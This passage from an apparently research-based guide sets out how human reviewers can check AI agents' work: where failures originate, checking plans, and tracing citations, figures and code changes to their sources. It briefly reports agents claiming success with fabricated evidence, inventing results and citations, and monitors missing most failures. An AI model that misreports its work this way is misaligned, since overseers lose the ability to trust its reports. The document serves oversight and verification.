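Human review reached only a third of the failures and was never the most direct control, but the table defines it narrowly, as a person receiving a packet of effects and evidence and then approving or stopping the work. A reviewer can also do by hand what several other rows describe, such as reading evidence that the agent ignored or asking where a stored fact came from. The table is therefore better read as a list of things for the reviewer to do than as a comparison of people and machines.

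The list also consists of judgements that nobody tested by rerunning the agents with a control in place to see whether the failure went away. An independent judge with access to the contradicting evidence might still have overlooked it. The annotating model rated its confidence as high in only 38 of its 96 records (one record concerned a run whose answer was correct), and no human has yet checked a sample of its labels.

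The only outside comparison is with human labels, which already marked a decisive step in each Who&When run. The error origin the model identified fell within one step of the human label in 59% of cases. It was earlier in 37 of the 88 runs and later in 11. When it was earlier, the wrong assumption was usually already in the plan or the list of known facts, and the step people marked acted on it. *Diagnosing with Insights* (Bi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in the human labels, which typically mark the first potential mistake, even though a capable agent may later repair it.

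A more serious limit for reviewers is that all 95 runs had failed, so the sample cannot show how often the same early mistakes occur in runs that succeed. The coding study gives some idea, because it included 610 successful runs, and in 71% of them the agent recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs received visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one signal in 92% of the successful runs, compared with 37% of the failed ones before recovery became impossible. A reviewer who stopped every run at its first mistake would interrupt many runs that would have succeeded.

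### How early origins fit with late errors

Failures begin in the first fifth or quarter of a run, but decisions and final answers contain many of the errors. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers counted. The 95-run study counted each failed run's main error once, at its origin. The error rates by stage include every span that relies on a mistake, so one bad assumption can add an error when the agent adopts it, another when the agent chooses a candidate because of it, and a third in the answer.

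The assumption may also go unnoticed at first. An agent that writes "the discounts are probably included in the invoice totals" has only made a guess, and its next searches may be sensible. The problem becomes visible when the agent treats the guess as a fact, by calculating the totals without adjusting for discounts or using those totals to recommend a supplier.

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that earlier mistakes lead to later ones. The study covered 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and people marked the first mistake in each. In 46% of the runs that went wrong, the first mistake was in reasoning or planning. AI models then classified each mistake in the software and computer-use runs as either new or a consequence of an earlier one. New mistakes made up 58%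 of all mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third.

The most common visible faults were also often symptoms of earlier mistakes. Faulty actions, such as invalid commands and pointless repetition, accounted for 45.1% of all mistakes, but only 35% of them were new, compared with 69% of reasoning mistakes. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. Harder tasks could explain some of that difference, since they make every step more likely to fail. Still, a reviewer who finds a cluster of failed commands should check the agent's assumptions just before the cluster began.

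The 39% also matters, because it means agents still make many new mistakes late in a run. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest reason not to rely on an early check alone. Its 1,140 failed runs had a median length of 145 steps, and the root error came a median of 48 steps before the end. A typical root error therefore came roughly two-thirds of the way through, although dividing one median by another is only a rough guide.

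The type of task may explain part of the contrast. Travel-planning tasks made up 685 of the 1,140 runs, and an agent planning a trip has to gather prices and options before it can misuse them. At around step 73 of one run, an agent read a nightly lodging price as the total for two nights. Later checks corrected the food and activity budget but not the lodging total. A reviewer reading the initial plan could not have caught this error, because the agent had not yet seen the price.

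People also disagree about where an error begins. When two annotators labelled the same run for Zhang and colleagues, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Rahman and colleagues found that in about 43% of failed runs the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point. It is usually enough for a reviewer to find a wrong commitment and the assumption it rests on, so they should not spend long looking for the exact step at which a run went wrong.

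All this suggests checking the plan before work starts and the main commitments before the final output. Checking the plan can stop an early mistake from spreading, and the later check can catch mistakes that could not have been seen in the plan.

### Checking the plan before work starts

A plan is short and easy to change. In the supplier-cost report, suppose the plan wrongly states that the invoice totals already include discounts. The reviewer could check this in a few minutes by comparing one invoice with its contract. If no one noticed the mistake until the work was finished, the agent would have to rerun the script, and the reviewer would have to recheck the headline figures.

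In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to write complete plans for 1,109 tasks and had an AI judge grade the results.

| Model | Correct plans | Plans that broke a constraint | Plans with a logic error | Plans that misunderstood the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74.5% | 16.4% | 6.3% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.3% | 16.7% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.1% | 24.4% | 11.4% | 1.0% |

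These models nearly always understood the general aim, so a reviewer learns little from seeing that a plan sounds right as a whole. Broken constraints were more than twice as common as logic errors. The reviewer should check the plan against the instruction one requirement at a time, including details such as the period to cover, the suppliers to leave out, the currency, and the actions the agent must not take. The requirements are just as important to an automatic monitor. Zhao and colleagues found that a monitor caught 3% of the failures caused by ignored requirements when it was given only the task's name, and 22% when it was also given the task's core requirements.

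The reviewer should also look for information that the plan needs and nobody has supplied. Sun and colleagues included tasks that were impossible because something essential was missing. GPT-5 declined 40% of these and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 19%. Otherwise the models mostly went ahead, which usually means filling the gap with an assumption. The reviewer can therefore ask the agent, "What are you assuming that I have not told you?"

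When agents work in teams, the reviewer needs to read the task as the working agents received it, because a plan that answers an altered version of the question well can still be useless to the person who asked. In 13 of the 95 failed runs, the trouble began during task setup, mostly because a managing agent passed on a garbled or substituted version of the question.

Some evidence suggests that better plans lead to better work. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Qwen model refine their plans with the benchmark's guidance before carrying them out, on 200 tasks from each of two tool-use benchmarks. Refinement improved the results for all three. But the models refined the plans themselves, and none was among the strongest even at the time, so the experiment does not show how much a human reviewer would improve a current agent's plan.

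An initial plan also cannot include assumptions the agent has not yet made. The agent that built a website in the wrong folder may have had a good plan. For longer jobs, the reviewer can ask the agent to look at the files and systems first, then report what it found and what it is now assuming. This requires one interruption and should expose some of the false assumptions the agent makes in the first few steps.

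### Tracing a commitment to its evidence

The second check comes after the agent has reached its conclusions but before anyone acts on them. Rahman and colleagues found that the final step looked correct by itself in 84.1% of failed software and computer-use runs. In the coding study, agents claimed success with fabricated evidence in 26% of failed runs, usually starting after the run was beyond recovery. The reviewer therefore has to work backward from the conclusion.

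Wang, Feng and colleagues describe a method that a human overseer can use. They list the claims that affect the answer and record where the agent introduced each claim, where it first mattered and which later spans used it. They then label the support for each claim as direct if the run establishes the decisive link, weak if the evidence is partial or implied, missing if nothing in the run establishes the claim, or conflicting if the evidence contradicts it. A weakly supported claim becomes an error when the agent treats it as settled and builds on it.

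In one of their cases, the task gave a set of clues describing a snooker match and asked for the total points scored by both players, which was 1,419. The agent wrongly settled on the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel. A reviewer would start with the agent's commitment to this match and look in the run for evidence that it fits each clue.

| Clue in the task | What the run contains | Support |
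|---|---|---|
| The match took place before 2022 | A final played in 2021 | Direct |
| Both players' high breaks fit a detailed pattern | Frame scores and break statistics, but no demonstration that they fit | Missing |
| The loser turned professional between 2010 and 2017 | The year 2016, which belongs to Zhao, the winner | Conflicting |
| The referee gained international status in a December before 2022 | Searches about Ben Williams that found no December date | Missing |

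The third row is enough to reject the agent's reasoning, and a reviewer can check it in a moment by noticing who won. Checking the figure alone would not have caught the mistake, because the agent had the right year for Zhao but applied it to the wrong player.

The problem goes back to the first of the run's eight spans, where the agent introduced the match. In the third, it called the match a strong candidate before testing it against all the clues. It spent the fourth, fifth and sixth spans searching for the referee's history, which was reasonable work on one clue but kept it busy with a match it should have dropped. In the seventh, it used Zhao's year for the loser, and in the eighth it continued on the same path and finished with the clues still unresolved. The experts marked the first, third, seventh and eighth spans as errors, so this run shows both the early origin and the late cluster.

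Knowing where an error began helps the reviewer decide what to send back. Asking the agent to look up Brecel's year would correct one line and leave the break pattern untested. The agent needs to reopen the search for the match and test each candidate against every clue before pursuing it. Rerunning the task may not help either. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that in 56 of the 95 failed runs the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so going back to an earlier point would only have repeated it.

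A reviewer can manage to read eight spans, but reading a run of 145 steps is much harder. Model judges are not yet dependable enough to do the tracing instead. The best of the six that Rahman and colleagues tested found the exact first mistake in fewer than a third of the failed software and computer-use runs. The reviewer can make tracing easier by telling the agent at the start to keep a list of its commitments, with the step and source that support each one. In the control table, source records were the most direct remedy more often than any other control, mainly because a rule against storing unsourced claims would have stopped many of the fabrications. The agent may still list a source that does not support the claim, so the reviewer should ask first about entries with no source and open the sources behind the commitments that would do the most harm if wrong.

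## Identifiers and figures: which details to trace to their source

A reviewer who traces a commitment back to its evidence usually ends at a small detail, such as an invoice number, a citation, a date or a sum of money. The 120-minute plan for the supplier-cost report left about 300 such details unchecked. Software can check some of them in seconds, so the reviewer needs to know which errors it will find and which can be found only by opening the source.

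### Three questions about an identifier

A reviewer can check whether an identifier exists, whether it refers to what the agent meant, and whether the source it identifies supports the claim. A detail can pass one of these checks and fail another.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model that was asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The model wrote that efficacy had stayed at about 91% and cited record 34407296 in PubMed, an index of biomedical papers. The record exists, but it is for an eye study that never mentions a vaccine. The efficacy figure was roughly right and the model named the correct trial, so only the identifier was wrong.

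Sometimes the source supports the claim but the name attached to it is wrong. *ReportBench* (2025) gives an example from OpenAI Deep Research, which credited a training method to "Kulkarni et al." and linked to a paper that does describe the method. Kulkarni did not co-write that paper but had written another on the same subject. A reviewer who only compared the claim with the linked page would have missed the mistake.

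To check an invoice number in the supplier-cost report, the reviewer would look it up in the accounting system, compare the supplier's name with the one in the report, and read the invoice to see whether it shows the discount the agent describes. Software can look up all 120 identifiers. If it also prints each record's supplier, date and amount next to the agent's sentence, a person can quickly spot most mismatched names. Reading the document takes longest, so the reviewer should save it for identifiers that support an important claim or that somebody is about to use.

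### Check digits and lookups

Many card, account and product numbers include a check digit, which a formula derives from the other digits. The Luhn formula, used on payment cards, starts from the right and doubles every second digit, subtracting 9 from any result above 9. The resulting digits must add up to a multiple of ten. The number 71357 passes because the sum is 7 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 7 = 20. If the agent miscopies the 3 as a 4, the sum is 21 and the number fails.

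The formula catches every single-digit error and almost every swap of neighbouring digits, but an invented number still has a one in ten chance of passing. International bank account numbers (IBANs) have two check digits, which cut that chance to about one in a hundred.

A check digit can't show that a real account number belongs to somebody else. The number 48926 also passes the Luhn test, with a sum of 30. If the agent copies it from the row below the correct supplier's, the payment goes to another company.

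A lookup checks whether a record exists in a database, so it catches invented numbers that happen to have a valid check digit. It works well for medical codes. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (2026) found that general-purpose models produced codes that do not exist in SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary, even when the researchers had marked the phrases that needed codes. Lookups also catch invented software package names. To catch an account number that exists but is wrong, though, the lookup has to return the account holder's name, and the reviewer has to compare that name with the company's own supplier records. The agent's notes are not enough, because the agent may have copied both the name and the number from the wrong row.

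Lookups also raise false alarms. Jeong's first audit counted temporary refusals from a busy database as missing records, which exaggerated the number of invented citations more than tenfold. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a tool called urlhealth that reduces this problem for web links. When a page is missing, the tool searches the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. If the archive has a copy, the page existed and has since gone offline. Otherwise, the agent probably invented the link.

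In tests, the link checker urlhealth could not classify 10–20% of links, often because a site blocked automated visitors or charged for access. When researchers opened 600 of these links in a full browser, 89% were live or merely blocked. A link that urlhealth cannot classify is therefore worth opening by hand, and the missing classification is not evidence that the link is false.

The share of citations that software can check also depends on the field. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), public databases were enough to determine whether nearly all academic and medical citations were real, but legal citations were unverifiable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones. The measured fabrication rate for law was low, about 18% under neutral instructions, partly because the software could not check some citations. Reviewers of legal briefs should expect to look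 up more cases themselves.

The agent can run lookups before the reviewer sees the report. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool, urlhealth, and let them correct their own links on 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It makes sense to require this check because it takes none of the reviewer's time. But it shows only that the links work, and an agent could replace a dead link with a live page that does not support its claim.

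### How often citations are invented or misattributed

Early chatbots invented many references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts a study by Walters and Wilder, who checked 636 references by hand and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 and 18% of those from GPT-4 were entirely fabricated. Many of the fabricated references paired a real author's name with a made-up title, which makes them hard to spot.

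More recent agents search for sources, but some of the links they give have probably never existed. Rao and colleagues tested 23,269 links from ten models and agents and found that the share of such links ranged from 3.0% to 13.3%, depending on the system. Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research agent had the highest rate, at 13.3% of 11,309 links, while OpenAI's had 3.5% of 4,121. All ten systems are older than the best models of late 2026.

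Jeong's audit covers 4,863 citations by GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, three open-weight models that could search biomedical databases. Only 0.7% of all the identifiers did not exist, but the share was about 15% for GLM-5.1, much higher than for the other two. Most of GLM-5.1's nonexistent identifiers were clinical trial registration numbers that it had supplied from its training instead of from a search. A reviewer can look for such identifiers by having software list every identifier in the report that never appears in a tool's results.

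One model judge found that 15.9% of 4,649 existing citations didn't support their claims, and a judge from a different model family found the same of 10.6% of 4,745. In a similar report with 100 citations, a lookup would find about one bad citation and miss another 10 to 16 that exist but don't support their claims. The true rate is uncertain, because no medical expert has checked the verdicts and non-experts in a small test flagged fewer citations. It could also be higher, because the stricter judge rated only 37.4% of the citations as fully supporting their claims and another 46.7% as partly supporting them, and a careful reader might reject some of the partial ones.

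Whether an agent drew a sentence from one source or several gives some idea of whether its citation needs checking. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied three open-source research systems on 20 tasks. They sampled up to 200 sentences from each part of a system and compared them with the material available to that part. In AI-Q, 3.8% of the snippets copied from a single page had lost necessary context, while 62.0% of the sentences summarizing all the pages from a search contained a mistake. In MS-Agent, the error rate was 0.9% for summaries of one document and 46.6% for research notes that drew on several.

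These rates include missing and incomplete citations as well as false statements, and the model that assigned the labels agreed with people on 76% of 50 sentences. The difference between one source and several is still large enough that a reviewer with time to open only a few sources should start with sentences that combine several documents.

Hirsch and colleagues also found that 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports arose in the component that assembled the report. About 31% of that component's errors were unsupported statements, and the rest were citation mistakes. The notes the component received were therefore usually adequate for the sentence in question, or at least were not where the recorded error began. In a system like this, a checker could find most of the errors by comparing the report with those notes, without reading every web page.

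### Numbers, dates and names

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, introduce HaluCheck, a benchmark that tests whether models can detect false statements. To choose which kinds of errors to include, they analysed English biographies and Chinese encyclopedia-style descriptions written by language models. Numbers and dates appeared especially often in false statements. However, the method counts every detail in a false statement, so a correct date next to a wrong place name still adds to the count for dates. The analysis also did not include agent reports.

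Other studies of models answering questions also found frequent errors in names, numbers and dates. *HalluScore* (2026) tested models on Arabic questions and found that wrong numbers and names were the most common errors in answers that were only partly wrong. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) found errors in 31.4% of 800 answers from real chats. The error rate was highest for questions about mathematics and numbers and questions about dates and times, at 60% each. In *FactNet* (2026), GPT-4o, a much older model, got 34.2% of English questions about dates and periods wrong. Across all types of fact, it often erred by giving a related detail, such as the date of someone's death instead of their birth.

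An agent that works from documents can copy a number instead of remembering it, and current agents rarely miscopy. *NumTrace* (Zhu, White and colleagues, 2026) asked three agents 540 questions about company filings and checked separately whether each figure in the answers matched the source and whether the agent described it correctly.

| Agent | Figures scored | Wrong digits or arithmetic | Right number, wrong meaning |
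|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1,454 | 1.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,347 | 1.2% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1,568 | 4.8% | 14.9% |

In one case, GPT-6 Astra was asked how many shares of Take-Two Interactive the Point72 group held at the end of 2022. It answered 256, a number it had copied correctly, but that was the holding of only one firm in the group. The whole group held 2,854,645 shares. Questions about group holdings made up 11% of the test and produced 44% of the errors of meaning. The last column also includes correct arithmetic on the wrong inputs.

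The agents had to use a fixed search system that often missed relevant passages, so an agent with better tools could have different rates. The scoring software also made mistakes in both directions, and a financial analyst's review suggests it was slightly too generous overall. Even so, the rates for Claude and GPT are close to the 5% error rate assumed for ordinary figures in the supplier-cost table. If Claude's rates applied to all 200 figures in that report, about two would have wrong digits or arithmetic and 12 would be real figures given the wrong meaning.

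Scientific papers written by agents contain the same kind of error. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had people trace 211 reported results to the files the agents had produced. They found 53 results without proper support, and in 47 of these the number was in the files but described something else. Examples included a standard deviation reported as an error rate and a single trial run reported as an average. In another paper, a supposed cost multiplier of 1.57 matched only a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

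The other six results had no source in the files, although an agent may have calculated some of them without saving the work. Agents do sometimes invent results. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a case in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro reported that it had catalogued 30 items in one historical text and 14 in another as a cross-check, but its code contains no such catalogue.

Searching the files for a reported number is therefore a weak test because, like a check digit, it passes a real number taken from the wrong place. In Alfaqeeh and colleagues' sample, this search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported results.

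### Checking figures, cheapest test first

The reviewer can start with tests that software runs on all 200 figures and then spend time on whatever remains doubtful or important.

The easiest check is whether the totals add up, the percentages sum to 100 and each column uses one unit. This finds dropped rows and simple mistakes. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), a test of AI systems on business documents, reports that errors such as a wrong numerator or denominator are common. Some of these errors make a table inconsistent, but a table with wrong figures can also pass this check.

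Next, the reviewer can check whether each figure falls in a plausible range, based on last year's value, a contract price or the size of the company. Suppose the agent compares three suppliers of the same service and reads Supplier C's amounts as dollars, when the file gives them in thousands of dollars.

| Supplier | Agent's figure | Correct figure | Last year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $412,000 | $412,000 | $405,000 |
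| B | $365,000 | $365,000 | $372,000 |
| C | $438 | $438,000 | $421,000 |
| Total | $777,438 | $1,215,000 | $1,198,000 |

The agent's total is the correct sum of its three figures, and every row has a dollar sign, so the table passes the arithmetic and unit tests. It fails the range test because Supplier C's cost is about a thousandth of last year's. A ratio close to 1,000 nearly always comes from a mistake in units. The error would lead the agent to name C as the cheapest supplier when it is the most expensive.

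The reviewer should have the software test each row, because testing only the total would be riskier. The total appears to have fallen by 35%, which is unusual but could be mistaken for the result of a successful savings programme.

The range test can also mislead. Claude Opus 5.5 reported one deferred-pay balance at JPMorgan as $0.54 million when the filing listed $542. For a senior executive at a large bank, $0.54 million looks normal and the correct $542 looks like a mistake. Comparing a figure with past values can mislead too. US investment managers reported their holdings in thousands of dollars until 3 January 2023 and in dollars after that, so a correct figure may look a thousand times too large next to an older one.

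A range check misses small errors unless the range is very narrow. In one task from *Office Comprehension Benchmark*, a model gave a company's revenue as $2,949 million, while the figure in the source was $2,977 million. The difference is less than 1%, so any sensible range would include the wrong figure.

Recomputing a figure from the data takes longer but catches mistakes in the calculation. The reviewer should use the formula in the instruction, since rerunning the agent's formula would repeat any error in it. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* found that some models ignored a formula they had been given and used their own assumptions. Recomputing cannot show whether the agent used the right inputs. If the agent used last year's invoices, the reviewer will get the same wrong total from the same files.

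Tracing a figure to its source is the slowest test and the only one that reliably finds a real number with the wrong meaning. The reviewer opens the original document and compares five things with the agent's sentence:

- whose figure it is
- what it measures
- which period it covers
- what unit it uses
- whether it covers one part or the whole group

Zhu and colleagues found errors on all of these points. For example, Claude reported Exxon's long-term debt due within a year as its total current debt, and DeepSeek used a first-quarter figure from Microsoft for the end of the financial year. Both numbers were in official filings, so a reviewer who only searched for the digits would have accepted them.

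### What clinical trials learned from tracing everything

Clinical trials have long used this slowest test, which is called source data verification. A monitor visits a hospital and compares entries in the trial's database with patients' original records. Checking every entry is expensive, and its benefit is doubtful. In *The Value of Source Data Verification in a Cancer Clinical Trial*, Tudur Smith, Stocken and colleagues (2012) compared one trial's data with and without full verification, because there was no empirical evidence that verification would affect a trial's comparison of treatments.

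*Statistical Considerations for Trials in Adjuvant Treatment of Colorectal Cancer* argues that random errors add almost no bias to a large randomized trial, which is a good reason to expect a small effect. A clerk is as likely to mistype a date for a patient on the new drug as for one on the old drug, so the mistakes tend to cancel out when researchers compare the groups.

In 2013, US and European drug regulators endorsed risk-based monitoring, which directs the most effort to errors that could harm patients or change the result. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* describes an emerging consensus that checking every entry is an inefficient way to find discrepancies and that some errors matter more than others, but it says evidence on the new approach was still sparse. The monitors in that study feared they would miss systematic errors if they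 made fewer visits, and the paper recommends that a central office also check the data.

In a recent trial protocol, *The effect of an adjunct psychosomatic intervention on perceived pain*, monitors verify all the data on consent, eligibility, random assignment, the main outcomes and adverse events, and 20% of the remaining data.

Some trials check their data only when somebody needs to rely on it. *Impact of retrospective data verification to prepare the ICON6 trial* (Embleton-Thirsk, Deane and colleagues, 2019) describes how the team behind ICON6, an ovarian cancer trial, verified its data retrospectively to prepare for a marketing application. I-SPY COVID, a trial of COVID-19 treatments, did no in-person verification while patients were enrolling, but from April 2021 a senior coordinator helped each new hospital enter its first five patients. A government funder later asked for in-person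 verification. *Systematic data capture reduces the need for source data verification*, an analysis of the trial, concludes that careful recording at the start leaves less to verify afterwards.

Reviewers of agents' work can divide their effort the same way. They can trace every detail that could change a decision or trigger a payment, check a fraction of the rest, and look closely at the first few items whenever the agent starts using a new source. As their equivalent of central checks, they can run the total and range tests on every figure.

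Reviewers should tolerate far fewer errors than a large trial can. An agent that misreads a column will usually misread every row, and those errors do not cancel out. A supplier report also has no second group whose matching errors would offset them, so one wrong unit can reverse a ranking. The source used for checking must also be independent of the agent. Alfaqeeh and colleagues found that their software at first treated the agent's finished paper as evidence for its own numbers, and they had to exclude those files.

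The 20% share would also be too large for the reviewer with 120 minutes, because tracing 38 of the 190 less important figures would take 114 minutes.

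## Code changes: which parts to read

Reading the whole script behind the supplier-cost report would take 110 of the reviewer's 120 minutes, so the reviewer has to choose which parts to read. Software teams face the same choice with every pull request an agent opens, and the published figures on how much they read seem at first to conflict.

### How much agent code people review

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61.4% of 33,596 agent pull requests on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Using a different measure, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that an average project merged 34.5% of its agent pull requests without human review, not far above the 30.5% for pull requests by people.

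| Study | Share | What was missing | Pull requests counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | 61.4% | Any recorded review, by a person or an AI tool | All by agents, merged or not |
| Duma and colleagues | 28.9% | Same | By agents, in repositories that also had human pull requests in the sample |
| Duma and colleagues | 34.5% | Same | By people, in those same repositories |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 34.5% | Human review | Merged, by agents, averaged over projects |
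| Agarwal and colleagues | 30.5% | Human review | Merged, by people, averaged over projects |
| Agarwal and colleagues | About 12% | Human review | Merged, by agents, all projects pooled, February 2026 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | About 14% | Human review | Merged, by people, all projects pooled |

The drop from 61.4% to 28.9% comes from leaving out repositories with no human pull requests in the sample. In those repositories, about 74% of agent pull requests had no recorded review. Many of these repositories may be projects where one person works alone with an agent, though the study does not establish this. Duma and colleagues also count reviews by AI tools. Only 16% of all agent pull requests show any sign of a person taking part.

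Agarwal and colleagues' averages give every project the same weight. Suppose one project merges 900 agent pull requests, 90 of them without review, and another merges ten, six of them without review. The average of the two rates is 35%, but only about 11% of the pull requests were merged without review. The averages also include the middle of 2025, when more than half of agent pull requests went unreviewed. The pooled figure for February 2026 is a better estimate of the chance that a given recent change went unreviewed.

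A recorded review can still be careless. Duma and colleagues count comments such as "lgtm" (looks good to me) as human review, and 28% of people's comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI tool. Their category also leaves out maintainers who read a change closely and approve it without comment. Agarwal and colleagues found that the person who invoked the agent was the only human reviewer in 40.1% of agent pull requests, while authors were the only reviewers of their own work in 21.5% of human pull requests.

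*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company that set out to double its pull request output. The load on each reviewer doubled, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Reverts and later fixes stayed flat, though these again reflect only faults that somebody noticed.

Teams seem to choose which changes to skip. Among projects that merge some pull requests unreviewed, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' test changes got no human review, compared with 41% of refactorings (changes to code's structure that should not alter its behaviour) and 25% of bug fixes. Tests are risky to skip even though customers never run them, because a reviewer who relies on passing tests to justify a quick look at the code needs to know what those tests check.

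### Where faults concentrate

Researchers have long known that software faults cluster. In a 2000 study of two releases of a large commercial system, Norman Fenton and Niclas Ohlsson reported that about 20% of the modules held roughly 60% of the faults testers found before release. But the modules with the most faults before release tended to have few afterward, and those that failed in use had often shown few or no faults in testing. A reviewer who chooses the files where tests have found the most bugs can therefore read the wrong ones.

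Large files also take longer to read, so researchers began to rank code by the defects a reviewer can expect to find per line read, a method called effort-aware defect prediction. This applies the rule of loss prevented per minute but uses lines in place of minutes. A 20-line change with a 5% chance of a defect therefore ranks above a 400-line change with a 30% chance.

Yasutaka Kamei and colleagues tested the idea in 2013 on changes from six open-source and five commercial projects. With 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change, their model found 35% of the changes that introduced defects. That is better than chance, but it leaves almost two-thirds unread. The measure also counts these changes equally, whether the defect is a misspelled label or a wrong payment.

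Some large companies score changes for risk before release. In 2024, Meta described a score that estimates whether a change will cause a severe incident. With a simple statistical model, holding back the riskiest 5% of changes would have caught 18.7% of those that caused such incidents, and holding back the riskiest 10% would have caught 27.9%. At the 5% setting, the model would have caught nearly four times as many harmful changes as random selection, but missed about four in five. A language model did better, but such scores depend on a long record of past incidents, which a small team does not have.

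A risk label on a file may not help reviewers much by itself, because it doesn't tell them what to look for. A 2013 study found no identifiable change in the behaviour of Google's developers when the company showed them which files a prediction algorithm had flagged as prone to bugs.

Agent code may be even harder to rank. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed merged pull requests made in 2025 by five coding agents. Within 30 days, 4.5% had received a direct fix, and half of those fixes came in the first week. Over the same period and in the same repositories, the odds of such a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes as for human changes (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). The 4.5% is closer to a minimum than an error rate, because it excludes faults that nobody found or repaired within the month.

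Of the signals visible at the time of merging, only the number of commits, or saved steps, in a pull request was much help in predicting which changes would later need a fix. Within a repository, ten times as many commits went with 6.1 times the odds of a fix. If a change with two commits had a 3% chance of needing a fix, one with 20 would have about a 16% chance. Changes with many commits are therefore worth a closer look. They probably come from difficult tasks.

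Size does predict whether a team accepts an agent's change. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026), the 28.5% of agent pull requests that were not merged tended to touch more lines and files and to fail more automated checks. Reviewers and automated checks therefore remove many of the obviously risky changes before a merge, which may be why size and failed checks are such weak predictors of faults in the changes that remain. Because there is little evidence about which change is wrong, a reviewer has to rank changes mostly by how much harm a fault would do.

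### Faults that pass the tests

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) measures how often agent code that passes automated tests is good enough to merge. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 agent pull requests, along with human changes their projects had already merged, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that about half of the ag
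 changes that passed the tests were unfit to merge.

The maintainers rejected changes for poor code quality, damage to other code, and failure to solve the problem. A reviewer who wants to prevent loss this week can be lenient about code quality but not about the other two. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, and the newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents that get feedback from a reviewer should do considerably better.

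Newer models still miss requirements that nobody wrote down. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) grades code changes against criteria set by open-source maintainers. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra at 42.8%. A solution that fails any blocking requirement scores zero and the others can earn partial credit, so the score is not a merge rate, and the share of solutions that met every blocking requirement must be at least as high. Cognition, which sells a coding agent, chose hard tasks, so ordinary work should also go better than these scores suggest.

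Knowing how an agent failed is more useful to a reviewer than knowing its score. One of the benchmark's criteria covers a bug that exists in two parallel parts of the code, although the instruction describes it in only one. An agent that fixes only the described part can pass every test written for the reported bug. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026), a study of 8,106 pull requests, also lists incomplete fixes among the problems associated with unmerged work.

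Some faults do no harm until someone later changes the code. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.8 had to send all warnings through a new logging function. For warnings of several lines, it sent the first line through the function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly today, but if someone later changes where the function sends its text, the first line of each of these warnings will go to the new place and the rest will still go to the error output.

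Tests that an agent supplies with its own change can be particularly uninformative. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined agents' fixes for slow code. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the agent's tests also passed on the old, slow version. Tests that only check that the results are unchanged should pass on both versions, but they don't show that the code became faster. When the study measured 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse.

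Automated analysis of merged agent code finds fewer ordinary bugs than "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain, but the bugs are often serious. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, compared the code before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents and found that most of the new issues were code smells. A reviewer who works through the warnings in order may spend most of the time on maintenance problems, so it is better to filter for bugs first.

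### Invented package names

Programs rely on packages, ready-made software that developers download from public registries. A model can name a package that does not exist. Joseph Spracklen and colleagues reported in 2025 that at least 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models and 21.7% of those named by open models were invented, across 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Those models are now old, and a current agent usually runs its code, so it would get an error when it tried to install a missing package.

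The remaining danger is that an attacker registers the invented package name. Models repeat invented names often enough to make this practical. When the researchers reran prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names came back in all ten repetitions. Once the attacker publishes a malicious package under such a name, the installation succeeds and a simple lookup finds the package.

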